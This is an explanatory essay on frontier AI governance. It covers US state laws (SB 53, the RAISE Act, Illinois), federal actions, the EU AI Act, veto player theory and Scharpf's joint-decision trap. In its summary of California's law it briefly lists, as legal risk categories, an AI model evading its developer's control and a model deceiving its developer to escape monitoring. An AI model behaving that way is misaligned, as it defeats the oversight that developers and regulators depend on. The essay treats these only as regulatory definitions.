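# Overlapping jurisdictions and veto points in the governance of frontier AI

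## Which authorities regulate frontier AI in the United States and the European Union

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them. Brookings describes them as large systems that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. No single public body decides how companies may build or release these models. In the United States, the federal government and the states both regulate them. In the European Union, the central institutions write the law and share enforcement with the 27 member states.

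Political scientists have studied arrangements like these for decades. Veto player theory is about whose agreement a policy change requires. Research on the "joint-decision trap" is about why systems that need their member governments' consent so often keep poor policies. Little of this work deals with AI, and applying it requires knowing which authorities hold which powers.

### What counts as frontier AI in law

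Legislators need a test that a company can apply to its own model, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

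The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times lower than the three state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a company can argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Act has no revenue test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the EU's extra duties but not to any of the three state laws.

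Training compute is easy to measure but is only a rough measure of danger. Tech Policy Press points out that a developer can keep a training run just under the threshold, better algorithms can get more out of the same computation, and work that takes little compute after the main run can change what a model can do. California's rule on fine-tuning only partly addresses the last problem, because a small addition to a model well below 10^26 operations leaves it below the threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them.

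### What federal authorities can do

Congress could impose safety duties on developers, create a licensing agency or displace state law. As of early December 2026, it had passed no general statute on frontier AI. According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), one House proposal would suspend state AI rules for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that goes further on safety by giving AI firms a duty of care and the federal government the power to block models. The draft would also override state laws.

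The president can sign or veto what Congress passes and can direct federal agencies by executive order, though an order cannot give an agency powers that no statute supports. The June 2026 order on advanced models set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a "voluntary framework" for sharing frontier models with the government, but disclaimed any mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the administration had no choice, because compulsory licensing would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one. A December 2025 order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but does not itself suspend any state law.

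The Commerce Department has two different roles. One is voluntary testing of models before release, which is run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The James Madison Institute, a think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024 and that many other leading labs have since agreed to do so. The center has no general power to block a release.

The department also administers export controls, which are legally binding. In June 2026 it used them to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was already on the market. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the law was never meant for this purpose and that the government applied no agreed threshold or formal test. The restriction ended on July 1.

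The federal government also influences developers in ways that go beyond its formal powers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The OpenAI episode gives some support to that claim as a description of the government's leverage, but developers can still legally decline. The framework also has a large gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

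### What the states require

State legislatures can regulate developers whose models reach their residents, wherever those developers have their offices. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that have done so for frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois.

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its central concept is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of these forms:

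- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a theft of model weights that leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

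Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report and, normally every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A large developer that breaks the publication and reporting rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the reporting duty, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

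New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a replacement, S. 8828, on March 27, 2026. The replacement follows California's law closely, according to a law firm's analysis, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It differs in its deadline for reporting incidents and in letting its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, write binding rules. California's agency has no comparable general power.

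Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026 and added an annual audit by an independent third party (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Administering body | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
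| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. DWT sees a common template that has become a national standard in practice, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The laws' definitions and main duties match, but their agencies, deadlines and audit rules differ. No state appears to require what another forbids, so a developer can probably comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty.

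State attorneys general take violators to court. In California, only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and New York and Illinois give private citizens no right to sue under their frontier laws. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. The unit will also help develop policy on emerging technology, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The Financial Services office handles registration and incident reports and opened its registration portal a week before James's announcement, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the new office's first full-time appointment.

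Attorneys general also have powers that are not specific to AI. New York recently widened its general business law so that the attorney general can pursue unfair or abusive conduct as well as deception, and Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) notes that the conduct no longer has to be "consumer-oriented". The law could presumably apply to a frontier AI developer's business practices.

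### Who makes and enforces the law in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, must then both approve the same text. The AI Act became law this way in 2024.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities, which some member states were late to appoint, supervise most products and services built with AI. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In the EU, much of the resulting information goes to the regulator, whereas California's SB 53 requires developers to post theirs on a public website (DWT, 2025).

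### Exclusive, concurrent and joint jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is **exclusive** when only one authority may act. Illinois law, for example, declares the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so Chicago cannot pass its own ordinance. This restricts only local governments, and Congress can still legislate. California also bars local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, while New York's law does not address local rules.

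Jurisdiction is **concurrent** when several authorities may each act separately. Suppose that in February 2027 someone steals a frontier model's weights and a person is injured as a result. A developer covered by both states' laws has 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California. Each state can investigate, and each attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, without having to consult the other state.

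Jurisdiction is **joint** when several authorities must agree before a decision can take effect. Amending the AI Act is a joint decision because the Parliament and the Council must both accept the new wording, and if either refuses, the existing wording stays in force.

### Overlap is not the same as a veto

Authorities overlap when more than one may act on the same matter. One has a veto over another when its refusal stops the other from acting. People often confuse the two, though their consequences are very different, and complaints about "too many regulators" may refer to either. Overlap can lead to duplicate paperwork or conflicting demands, but one regulator can still act when another does not.

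In the United States, most authorities with overlapping jurisdiction over frontier AI cannot veto each other's actions. The Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, but Illinois enacted its law anyway, because a state needs no federal permission to legislate. Authorities that overlap can also cooperate. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

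The states have also planned for federal rules on the same subject, and each state decides whether a federal standard is good enough to replace its own. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard as a substitute if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York has a similar clause but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois adds the condition that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

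Congress can displace state law by statute, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. But a state law does not need Congress's consent to take effect, and it applies until Congress displaces it or a court strikes it down.

Each legislature's own procedure contains real vetoes. When Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she stated that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity" and that she had agreed on changes with the legislature. The replacement became law three months later. Her power to refuse to sign probably helped produce that agreement, though this is an inference.

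### Blocking a rule and blocking a release

A veto can apply to a rule or to a model, and deadlock has opposite effects in the two cases.

If the people who must agree on a new rule cannot agree, the existing law continues, so deadlock favours whoever prefers that law, whether industry or its critics. Developers stay free to release models where the law is permissive, but strict requirements also stay in force. For example, if California's legislature and governor could not agree on a bill to repeal SB 53, developers would still have to publish their frameworks.

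Where the law requires release approval, a company cannot put a model on the market until one or more authorities approve it. If the authorities disagree or never answer, the model stays off the market.

None of the state laws described here requires such an approval, and neither does the AI Act for general-purpose models. California lets a developer publish its transparency report at the same time as it deploys the model. New York comes closer, because the State Senate's S. 8828 bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs. But this is a registration duty, which a developer meets by filing and paying. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact persons, and the statute sets no safety test that a model must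 pass. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

An authority's power to stop a release also differs from a duty on the developer to obtain approval. The practical difference is whether the model is available while the authorities disagree. Commerce's action against Fable 5 was a stop order, so the model would have stayed available if officials had failed to agree on the order.

The two kinds of deadlock can also occur one after the other. A bill might, for example, require two federal agencies to approve every frontier release. If the House and Senate cannot agree on the bill, companies continue releasing models as before. If the bill passes but the agencies cannot agree about a particular model, the company cannot release it.

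## Veto points and veto players: why rules become hard to change

Either chamber of Congress can block a federal bill on frontier AI, and the president can veto it. Political scientists explain such failures in two related ways. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, studied veto points, the stages in a decision process at which someone can stop a proposal. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, studied veto players, the people and bodies who must agree to a change, and what each of them wants. Both wrote about changes to rules, so a veto in their sense keeps the existing law in force. They developed these ideas on older subjects such as health insurance, so applying them to AI is an inference.

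### Veto points

Immergut asked why national health insurance developed differently in Sweden, France and Switzerland. As late as 1929, government health insurance in all three countries amounted to subsidies for voluntary schemes run by mutual societies. Politicians in each country later proposed similar reforms, and private doctors objected. By 1970 Switzerland still had no national health insurance. France had introduced it, along with controls on doctors' fees, and Sweden had gone further by putting its hospital doctors on salary.

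The usual measures of power do not show that Swiss doctors were more powerful than Swedish or French ones. Doctors were scarcest in Sweden, with one for every 1,120 inhabitants in 1959, against one for every 710 in Switzerland, so the Swedes should have been able to drive the hardest bargain. French doctors were the worst organised, with at most 60% in a medical union, compared with over 90% in the other two countries, yet they did better politically than the Swedes. The Swiss doctors won the most and never went on strike.

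Immergut's explanation is the route a bill had to take. In Sweden, the Social Democrats had stable majorities in parliament, so whatever the cabinet decided became law, and doctors who failed to persuade the cabinet had no later chance to block its decision. In the French Fourth Republic, governments depended on shifting coalitions. Doctors and pharmacists held 5.8% of the seats, spread across several parties that governments needed, and no party dared to introduce a bill on fees. The constitution of 1958 then allowed the executive to legislate by decree. Within two years, Charles de Gaulle's government had imposed fee controls and salaried hospital practice. Majorities in both chambers proposed their own laws in response, which the government ignored. French doctors were still opposed and organised, but they could no longer block reform in parliament.

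A veto point can shape a law even if nobody uses it. In Switzerland the veto point was the referendum. In 1949 a law that included compulsory insurance for low earners passed one chamber unanimously and the other with three votes against, but the voters rejected it. Officials then began to write bills that nobody would want to challenge. When they prepared a new reform in 1961, they left out both compulsory insurance and limits on fees. Chiropractors, whom the medical association refused to recognise, won equal coverage because they collected nearly 400,000 signatures on a petition, which showed that they could force a referendum too.

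Elections also create and remove veto points. The Swedish government had enough seats to pass a plan for a national health service in 1948, but dropped it when the press and the opposition parties turned it into an election issue.

On this account, an AI developer has no veto, however much it spends on lobbying. To stop a bill, it has to persuade an official who has the power to do so. New York's governor had that power in December 2025, when the first RAISE Act needed a signature, so a developer or safety group with access to the governor had more influence then than one with allies in the legislature's minority.

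### Veto players

Tsebelis associates the veto with an actor instead of a stage of lawmaking. Some veto players are institutional, meaning that a constitution gives them their role. In the United States they are the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the president. Other veto players are partisan. In a parliamentary system, a coalition government usually needs the consent of each member party before it sends a bill to parliament, so each party can stop the bill.

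Tsebelis adds preferences to work out how far a successful bill can move policy. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and prefers policies closer to that point. The **winset** of the status quo is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the existing one. The **core** is the set of policies that no alternative can defeat. Once policy is in the core, any move makes at least one veto player worse off, so the winset is empty. When the winset is small, only small changes can pass. Tsebelis uses its size to measure policy stability, which depends on three things.

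The number of veto players matters because each new one can only remove options. Any change that four players accept is also acceptable to three of them. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the example of the Single European Act. By custom, each national government could block a decision in the Council until the Act introduced qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority. This turned many veto players into one collective player, and the EU then completed its single market within five years.

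Distance matters because players who want very different things share fewer improvements on existing policy.

Cohesion, or how far a body's members agree, has a less obvious effect. When chambers vote by simple majority on several issues at once, a divided chamber will accept a wider range of proposals than a united one, because different majorities can form. Tsebelis puts a bound on this range. Every proposal that can win a majority lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre of the members' positions, where *d* is the distance from the status quo to that centre and *r* is the radius of a small central region called the yolk. A united chamber has a small *r*, so it behaves almost like a single person.

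When a body needs more than a simple majority, division among its members makes change harder, because the winning side has to include members further from the middle. The US Senate needs a three-fifths vote to end a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote, so 41 of its 100 members can block most bills. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. This seems to contradict Tsebelis's theory, but he argues that the filibuster forces parties to cooperate in either case.

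### A worked example

Suppose policies on frontier AI lie on a scale of strictness from 0, where developers have no duties, to 10, where nobody may train a frontier model. Three veto players have ideal points at 2, 5 and 6. Each player prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal point, whether that policy is stricter or looser. The numbers are invented for illustration.

If the existing rule is at 1, the player at 2 prefers anything between 1 and 3 to it, because those policies are less than one point away from 2. The player at 5 would accept anything up to 9, and the player at 6 would accept anything stricter than the existing rule. All three can therefore agree on anything up to 3, where the player at 2 is no better off than under the existing rule. The players at 5 and 6 want a much stricter rule, but the player at 2 would veto it.

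If the status quo *s* is below every player's ideal point, the highest policy on which the players can agree is 2*m* − *s*, where *m* is the lowest ideal point. Here that is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. If *s* is above every ideal point, the same formula with the highest ideal point as *m* gives the lowest policy on which they can agree. If *s* lies between the lowest and highest ideal points, no change is possible.

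| Existing rule | Ideal points of the veto players | What all of them prefer to the existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 6 | Between 1 and 3 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | Between 1 and 3 |
| 1 | 1.5, 2, 5, 6 | Between 1 and 2 |
| 1 | 0.5, 2, 5, 6 | Nothing |
| 4 | 2, 5, 6 | Nothing |
| 8 | 2, 5, 6 | Between 4 and 8 |

A fourth player at 4 makes no difference. It would accept anything up to 7, so it never objects to a proposal that the player at 2 supports. Tsebelis calls this absorption, meaning that a veto player whose ideal point lies among those of the others adds no constraint. A fourth player at 1.5 would lower the limit to 2, because it is almost content with the existing rule. A player at 0.5 wants a weaker rule than the existing one, so it would block everything the others want.

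Counting the bodies that must approve an AI bill can therefore be misleading. Adding one with middling views doesn't make the bill harder to pass, while adding one that prefers present law can block it completely. The fourth player need not be a new institution. Suppose the typical senator is at 5 but 41 senators are at 1.5 or below. A stricter bill needs at least one of those 41 votes to end a filibuster, so the limit falls to 2.

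Absorption also works when policy has several dimensions, such as strictness and the size of penalties. Tsebelis proves this by supposing that all the existing players prefer some proposal X to the status quo. Their ideal points must then all lie on X's side of the boundary halfway between X and the status quo. A newcomer whose ideal point lies inside the shape formed by joining those points must be on that side as well, and so also prefers X.

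### How state laws change the bargaining in Congress

Now suppose that state laws move the effective status quo to 4 before Congress acts. Of the three federal players, the one at 2 wants a weaker rule, and the ones at 5 and 6 want a stricter one. Any move from 4 makes at least one of them worse off, so they cannot agree on any change. State laws have moved policy into the core, which in this example runs from 2 to 6.

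Without the state laws, policy would have started at 1, and the federal players could have agreed on a rule of at most 3, because the player at 2 would have rejected anything higher. With the state laws, a rule of 4 stays in place. The players at 5 and 6 would block a bill that suspended those laws without replacing them, because it would move policy back towards 1.

States cannot veto federal law, but by legislating first they can change the status quo from which Congress bargains. That can determine which side in Congress needs to win a vote and which only needs to prevent one.

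This works only up to a point. If the states moved the status quo to 8, all three federal players would want a weaker rule and could agree on anything between 4 and 8. Very strict state laws might therefore lead to a federal law that overrides them. Even so, the player at 6 would rather keep a rule of 8 than accept one below 4.

The example leaves out the value of uniformity, which matters a great deal in the debate over federal preemption. Some members of Congress may want a single national rule, whatever its strictness. If all three players value uniformity, each might prefer a national rule at 4 to a set of different state laws with the same average strictness, and a deal becomes possible again. State laws therefore make a federal deal hardest when members of Congress care more about how strict the rules are than about whether they are uniform.

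### Who writes the proposal

The winset contains the policies that could pass. Which one passes depends on the agenda setter, the player who writes the proposal that the others must accept or reject. If the existing rule is at 1, the player at 2 would propose exactly 2, and the others would accept because they prefer 2 to 1. The player at 6 would propose something just below 3. In this case, who drafts the proposal changes the outcome by about one point on the scale.

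Tsebelis (2000) attributes this advantage to Congress rather than the president. A president can dominate public debate, but Congress decides the content of the bill. He cites Bill Clinton's health plan, which the administration drafted over two years and congressional committees then altered so heavily that it collapsed. If the House and Senate pass different versions of an important bill, a conference committee often writes the final one, so who sits on it can decide the result.

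Drafting gives no advantage if the winset is empty. With the existing rule at 4, nobody in the example can write a bill that the other two will accept. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) argues more generally that agenda setting matters less as policy becomes more stable.

Politicians can sometimes avoid a veto player by using a different procedure. When the French president François Mitterrand refused to sign a right-wing government's ordinances, the government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. American presidents can likewise avoid Congress by issuing executive orders, within the limits of existing law.

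Disagreement among legislators also gives courts and agencies more freedom. If an agency reads an old statute in a new way, the legislature can reverse that reading only if its veto players agree on a new law. Tsebelis notes that the European Court of Justice made its most important decisions while the member governments needed unanimity to legislate, and became less active afterwards. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Claude Fable 5 fits this pattern, because Congress would have needed to pass a law to forbid the practice, probably over the president's opposition. Veto players can restrict this freedom by writing detailed limits into the original statute, if they can agree on them.

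### Tests of the theory

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested these ideas on laws and government decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He found the laws in an International Labour Organization database and an international encyclopedia of labour law. He expected governments to produce fewer significant laws when their veto players were further apart. He also expected more laws from governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors.

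On a single left–right scale, absorption implies that only the two most extreme veto players matter, so the key measure was the ideological distance between them. As the theory predicted, governments with a greater distance passed fewer significant laws, and the relationship remained statistically significant after he controlled for how long governments lasted and how much they differed from earlier ones.

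The evidence was thin, however. Tsebelis's study covered 75 significant laws, an average of five per country (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017, *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*). When Tsebelis separated the governments by type, the effect had the expected direction in every group but was statistically significant only for minimal winning coalitions, which lose their majority if any one party leaves.

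Counting only the laws that passed also leaves out failed attempts. Researchers studying similar labour legislation tried to correct for this. According to *Data Base and Sampling*, country specialists in 18 West European countries added a random selection of unsuccessful bills so that the researchers could study how likely a bill was to pass and how long it took.

Angelova and colleagues ran a much larger test. They read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, checked them against more than 200 OECD surveys, and recorded about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy across 13 countries over 20 years. They used election manifestos to place the parties on a left–right scale. They could not observe the status quo directly, so they approximated it with the average position of governments over the previous four years.

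Governments introduced more reforms during economic crises and when they were further from their predecessors. Ideological distance between the veto players had no clear effect across all governments taken together, but it did reduce the number of reforms under minimal winning coalitions. The larger study's results therefore match Tsebelis's when he separated the governments by type. Disagreement slows reform when every partner must consent, and there is little sign that it does so otherwise.

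The evidence on industry regulation is more mixed. *Political and Societal Veto Players in Regulatory Reform* (Bauer, Häge and Schneider, 2004) found that the simple veto player model did not explain when OECD countries reformed their telecommunications sectors, though an extended version did better.

Neither of the two larger tests included the United States. Angelova and colleagues' main models also control for each country's permanent features, so they cannot estimate the effect of an institution that never changes, such as a second chamber. They are better evidence about disagreement between political partners than about the number of institutions that must approve a law.

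### Ganghof's objections

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) reviewed veto player research and found that researchers repeatedly have trouble identifying the veto players, showing that different veto players are equivalent, and specifying what each wants.

It is often unclear who counts as a veto player. Some coalitions contain more parties than they need for a majority, so they can pass bills without every partner's votes. Minority governments need votes from parties outside the government. Tsebelis counts all the parties in government and no others. He argues that a coalition can override a partner, but the partner may then resign from the government. Minority governments, he argues, usually sit in the middle of the political spectrum and have procedural powers that let them pass bills with support from either side.

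These replies are only partly convincing. The political scientist Kaare Strøm has objected that a small surplus party's threat to resign is weak because it gains little by resigning. Other researchers found that the theory predicted better when they counted the opposition parties that support a minority government. The results of Angelova and colleagues also suggest that Tsebelis's definition is too broad.

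This objection matters less for federal legislation in the United States, where the House and the Senate must both pass a bill and only large majorities in both can override a presidential veto. Courts are harder to classify. Tsebelis left them out of his original list, but later argued that a court should count as a veto player when it interprets a constitution, because legislators cannot easily reverse its decision.

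Veto players whose consent is necessary may still behave differently from one another. A party, unlike a court, can trade its vote on an AI bill for a concession on taxes. Parties also want to win elections, so an opposition party may reject a bill it prefers to existing law because the government would get the credit, as Ganghof and Thomas Bräuninger argued in later work. If senators behave this way, Congress will fail to pass some AI bills that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and a winset based on policy preferences alone will make agreement look easier than it is.

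Preferences are the hardest part to measure. Party manifestos can place a government on a left–right scale, but it is not obvious where rules on frontier AI belong on it. Votes are more direct evidence, but using them can be circular. If a senator is placed at 1.5 only because of a vote against a bill, that position cannot explain the vote.

Researchers who already know the outcome can also choose the players and positions that fit it. Tsebelis admits part of this problem, writing that when a new law combines several issues, the status quo can be hard to identify in advance, even if one can explain the result afterwards. He therefore predicts the average result over many possible status quos, which works for comparing 15 countries but helps little in forecasting the fate of one bill. The status quo for frontier AI is especially hard to identify because it consists of state laws, export controls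 and a federal framework that the government has not published.

In *Vetospieler und Institutionen*, Ganghof and Schulze (2015) separate the pure theory from its application and its testing. The strictness example is pure theory, so its results follow from its assumptions but do not show that Congress resembles the example. To test whether it does, researchers should write down the veto players, their positions and the status quo before the vote.

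### When stability protects a rule

Tsebelis takes no side on whether policy stability is desirable. People who dislike the existing policy want a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it want the opposite. Many economists value stability because businesses can plan when a government cannot easily change policy, while many political scientists worry about governments that cannot respond to new problems.

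Research on public finances shows both effects. According to Tsebelis, Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players tend to keep whatever pattern of deficits they already have. Italy kept running high deficits and Switzerland low ones. Similarly, Daniel Treisman found in a study of 87 countries that federal systems kept inflation low in most developed countries and high in most developing ones.

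The same is true of rules on frontier AI. Suppose Congress somehow passed a law at 5 on the scale of strictness, and the veto players were still at 2, 5 and 6. The player at 2 would like to weaken it, but the other two would refuse. The gridlock that safety advocates might have complained about before the law passed would then protect it.

The protection lasts only while at least one veto player prefers the current rule to a weaker one. If an election replaced all three players with new ones at 1, 2 and 3, they would all want a weaker law and could agree on anything between 1 and 5. If just one player at 5 remained, the law would survive unchanged.

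A law can also lose its effect while its text stays the same. In a 2004 article on health care in five rich countries, Jacob Hacker described "change without reform", in which many small adjustments transformed a system that governments had not formally restructured. AI rules may be especially exposed to this because the technology changes so quickly. For example, if dangerous models come to need less computation than California's threshold, the law will be weaker in practice. Veto players who can block the law's repeal can also block an amendment to fix it.

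Legislators can reduce this risk by leaving some decisions to a body that does not need their agreement each time. Tsebelis gives the example of US monetary policy, which Congress has handed to an independent agency. New York has done something similar on a small scale by giving its new office the power to write rules, while any change to California's definitions still needs a new law. New York's rules should therefore be easier to update, but also easier for a regulator to weaken.

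All of this assumes that the old rule continues if nobody agrees on a new one. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" is more accurate than "status quo", because disagreement sometimes leads to a different outcome. Fritz Scharpf, who studied joint decisions in Germany and the EU, uses the term "default condition". If an AI law expires on a fixed date, for example, any one veto player can end it by refusing to renew it.

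## The joint-decision trap: when central decisions need the member governments' consent

In Germany and the European Union, member governments are among the veto players in central decisions. Germany's state (Länder) governments vote in the Bundesrat, the upper chamber of the federal legislature, and ministers from the EU's member governments vote in the Council. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, argued that such systems tend to produce poor policies and then keep both the policies and the procedure that produced them.

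Fritz Scharpf wanted to explain why the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had neither become a federal state nor fallen apart. He described its condition as "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress". His cases were farm prices, hospitals, schools and regional subsidies, so applying his argument to AI law is an inference.

### How the trap works

In Germany's Bundesrat, the Land governments cast the votes, so they defend their own budgets and administrative powers as well as their voters' wishes. A US senator, by contrast, represents the voters of a state, and the state's government has no vote in the Senate. Scharpf expected central policy in a system like Germany's to respond less to citizens and more to the convenience of governments.

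He also assumed that these governments must agree unanimously, or nearly so. The law sometimes requires this, but the habit can also develop without a legal rule. A government that could win a majority vote today may lose one next year, so a cautious government will protect everyone's veto to keep its own. German ministries behaved this way even where the law let them decide by majority. Länder that would have gained from a federal proposal declined to support it until almost all the others had agreed.

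They had a historical reason for doing so. In the 1950s Konrad Adenauer's federal government often got its way by winning over selected Länder. According to Scharpf's *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap?* (2005), the Länder resolved never again to let a federal government play them off against each other. By the 1970s they had secured constitutional guarantees that federal grants would not depend on deals with individual Länder.

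The next premise is that the default condition, meaning what happens if negotiators fail to agree, changes once a common policy exists. When governments first consider a common policy, each remains free to act alone if talks fail. None will join unless it expects to do better than that, so the first agreement probably benefits everyone. Once the policy exists and no government can easily leave, it stays in force if they fail to agree on a change.

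Suppose three governments, A, B and C, adopt a common policy. The numbers are invented and stand for how well each government does.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Common policy when adopted | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Same policy after circumstances change | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Proposed new policy | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |

A failed negotiation leaves the old policy in force, so A compares the 5 it would get from the new policy with the 6 it gets from the old one, and refuses. If failure instead let each government act alone again, A would get only 3 and would accept the new policy. A's refusal leaves B and C worse off than if they had never joined, so the unanimity rule that protected all three governments when they made the agreement now protects only A.

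This explains why a bad policy lasts, but not why the governments keep the voting rule. Scharpf argues that they keep it because they defend their own institutional powers. During the 1970s the German federal government faced unemployment and inflation, and needed the Länder to cooperate. The Länder never refused outright, since a refusal might have turned their veto into a national political issue. Instead, they compromised on policy in return for a stronger position. The federal share of total tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983, while the Länder gained more control over how the federal government used its powers.

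The federal government could have fought the Länder over the veto itself, but only by risking a complete blockage during an economic crisis. Each compromise made sense at the time, but together they weakened the federal government. Similarly, even European governments that disliked European integration preferred accepting an unwelcome policy to giving up control over later ones.

Scharpf defines the joint-decision trap as an institutional arrangement that inherently tends to produce worse policies than a unitary government with similar resources could achieve. Everyone with the power to change the arrangement nevertheless prefers it to any small step away from it. A large reform might leave them all better off, but many would have to accept losses first.

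### Germany's joint programmes

In 1969 Germany amended its constitution to let the federal government and the Länder (states) plan and pay for some policies together. These included university construction, regional industrial policy and investment in farming. The Länder had previously dominated these areas, but many people doubted that the smaller or poorer states could manage them alone.

Hospital building shows how joint finance led to overspending. Health insurers covered hospitals' running costs, and the joint programme reimbursed their investment costs. Each Land's share of the federal money depended on its population, so a Land that already had enough hospitals would lose federal money if it stopped building. This led to considerable excess capacity. Joint finance also made such projects unusually attractive to politicians, because each level of government could take full credit while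 paying only part of the bill.

Regional industrial policy started out better. The governments agreed on economic criteria and used econometric analysis to select areas for subsidies, mostly in rural districts and along West Germany's eastern border. After 1974, a recession pushed unemployment in some old industrial regions well above the level in many of the subsidised areas. The Länder could not agree to move money from the subsidised areas to these regions, so the federal government had to find extra funds for the car-making regions, and later for steel and shipbuilding regions, while the old subsidies continued. Regions again competed to attract firms with public money, which the original programme was meant to stop.

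In education the problem was deadlock. The first drafts of a national education plan were progressive, and nine of the eleven Land prime ministers had to approve the plan. Negotiators kept weakening the text to try to reach agreement. Meanwhile public enthusiasm faded and the money ran short, so even the expansion of schooling that both sides wanted suffered. The governments gave up on the plan in 1982.

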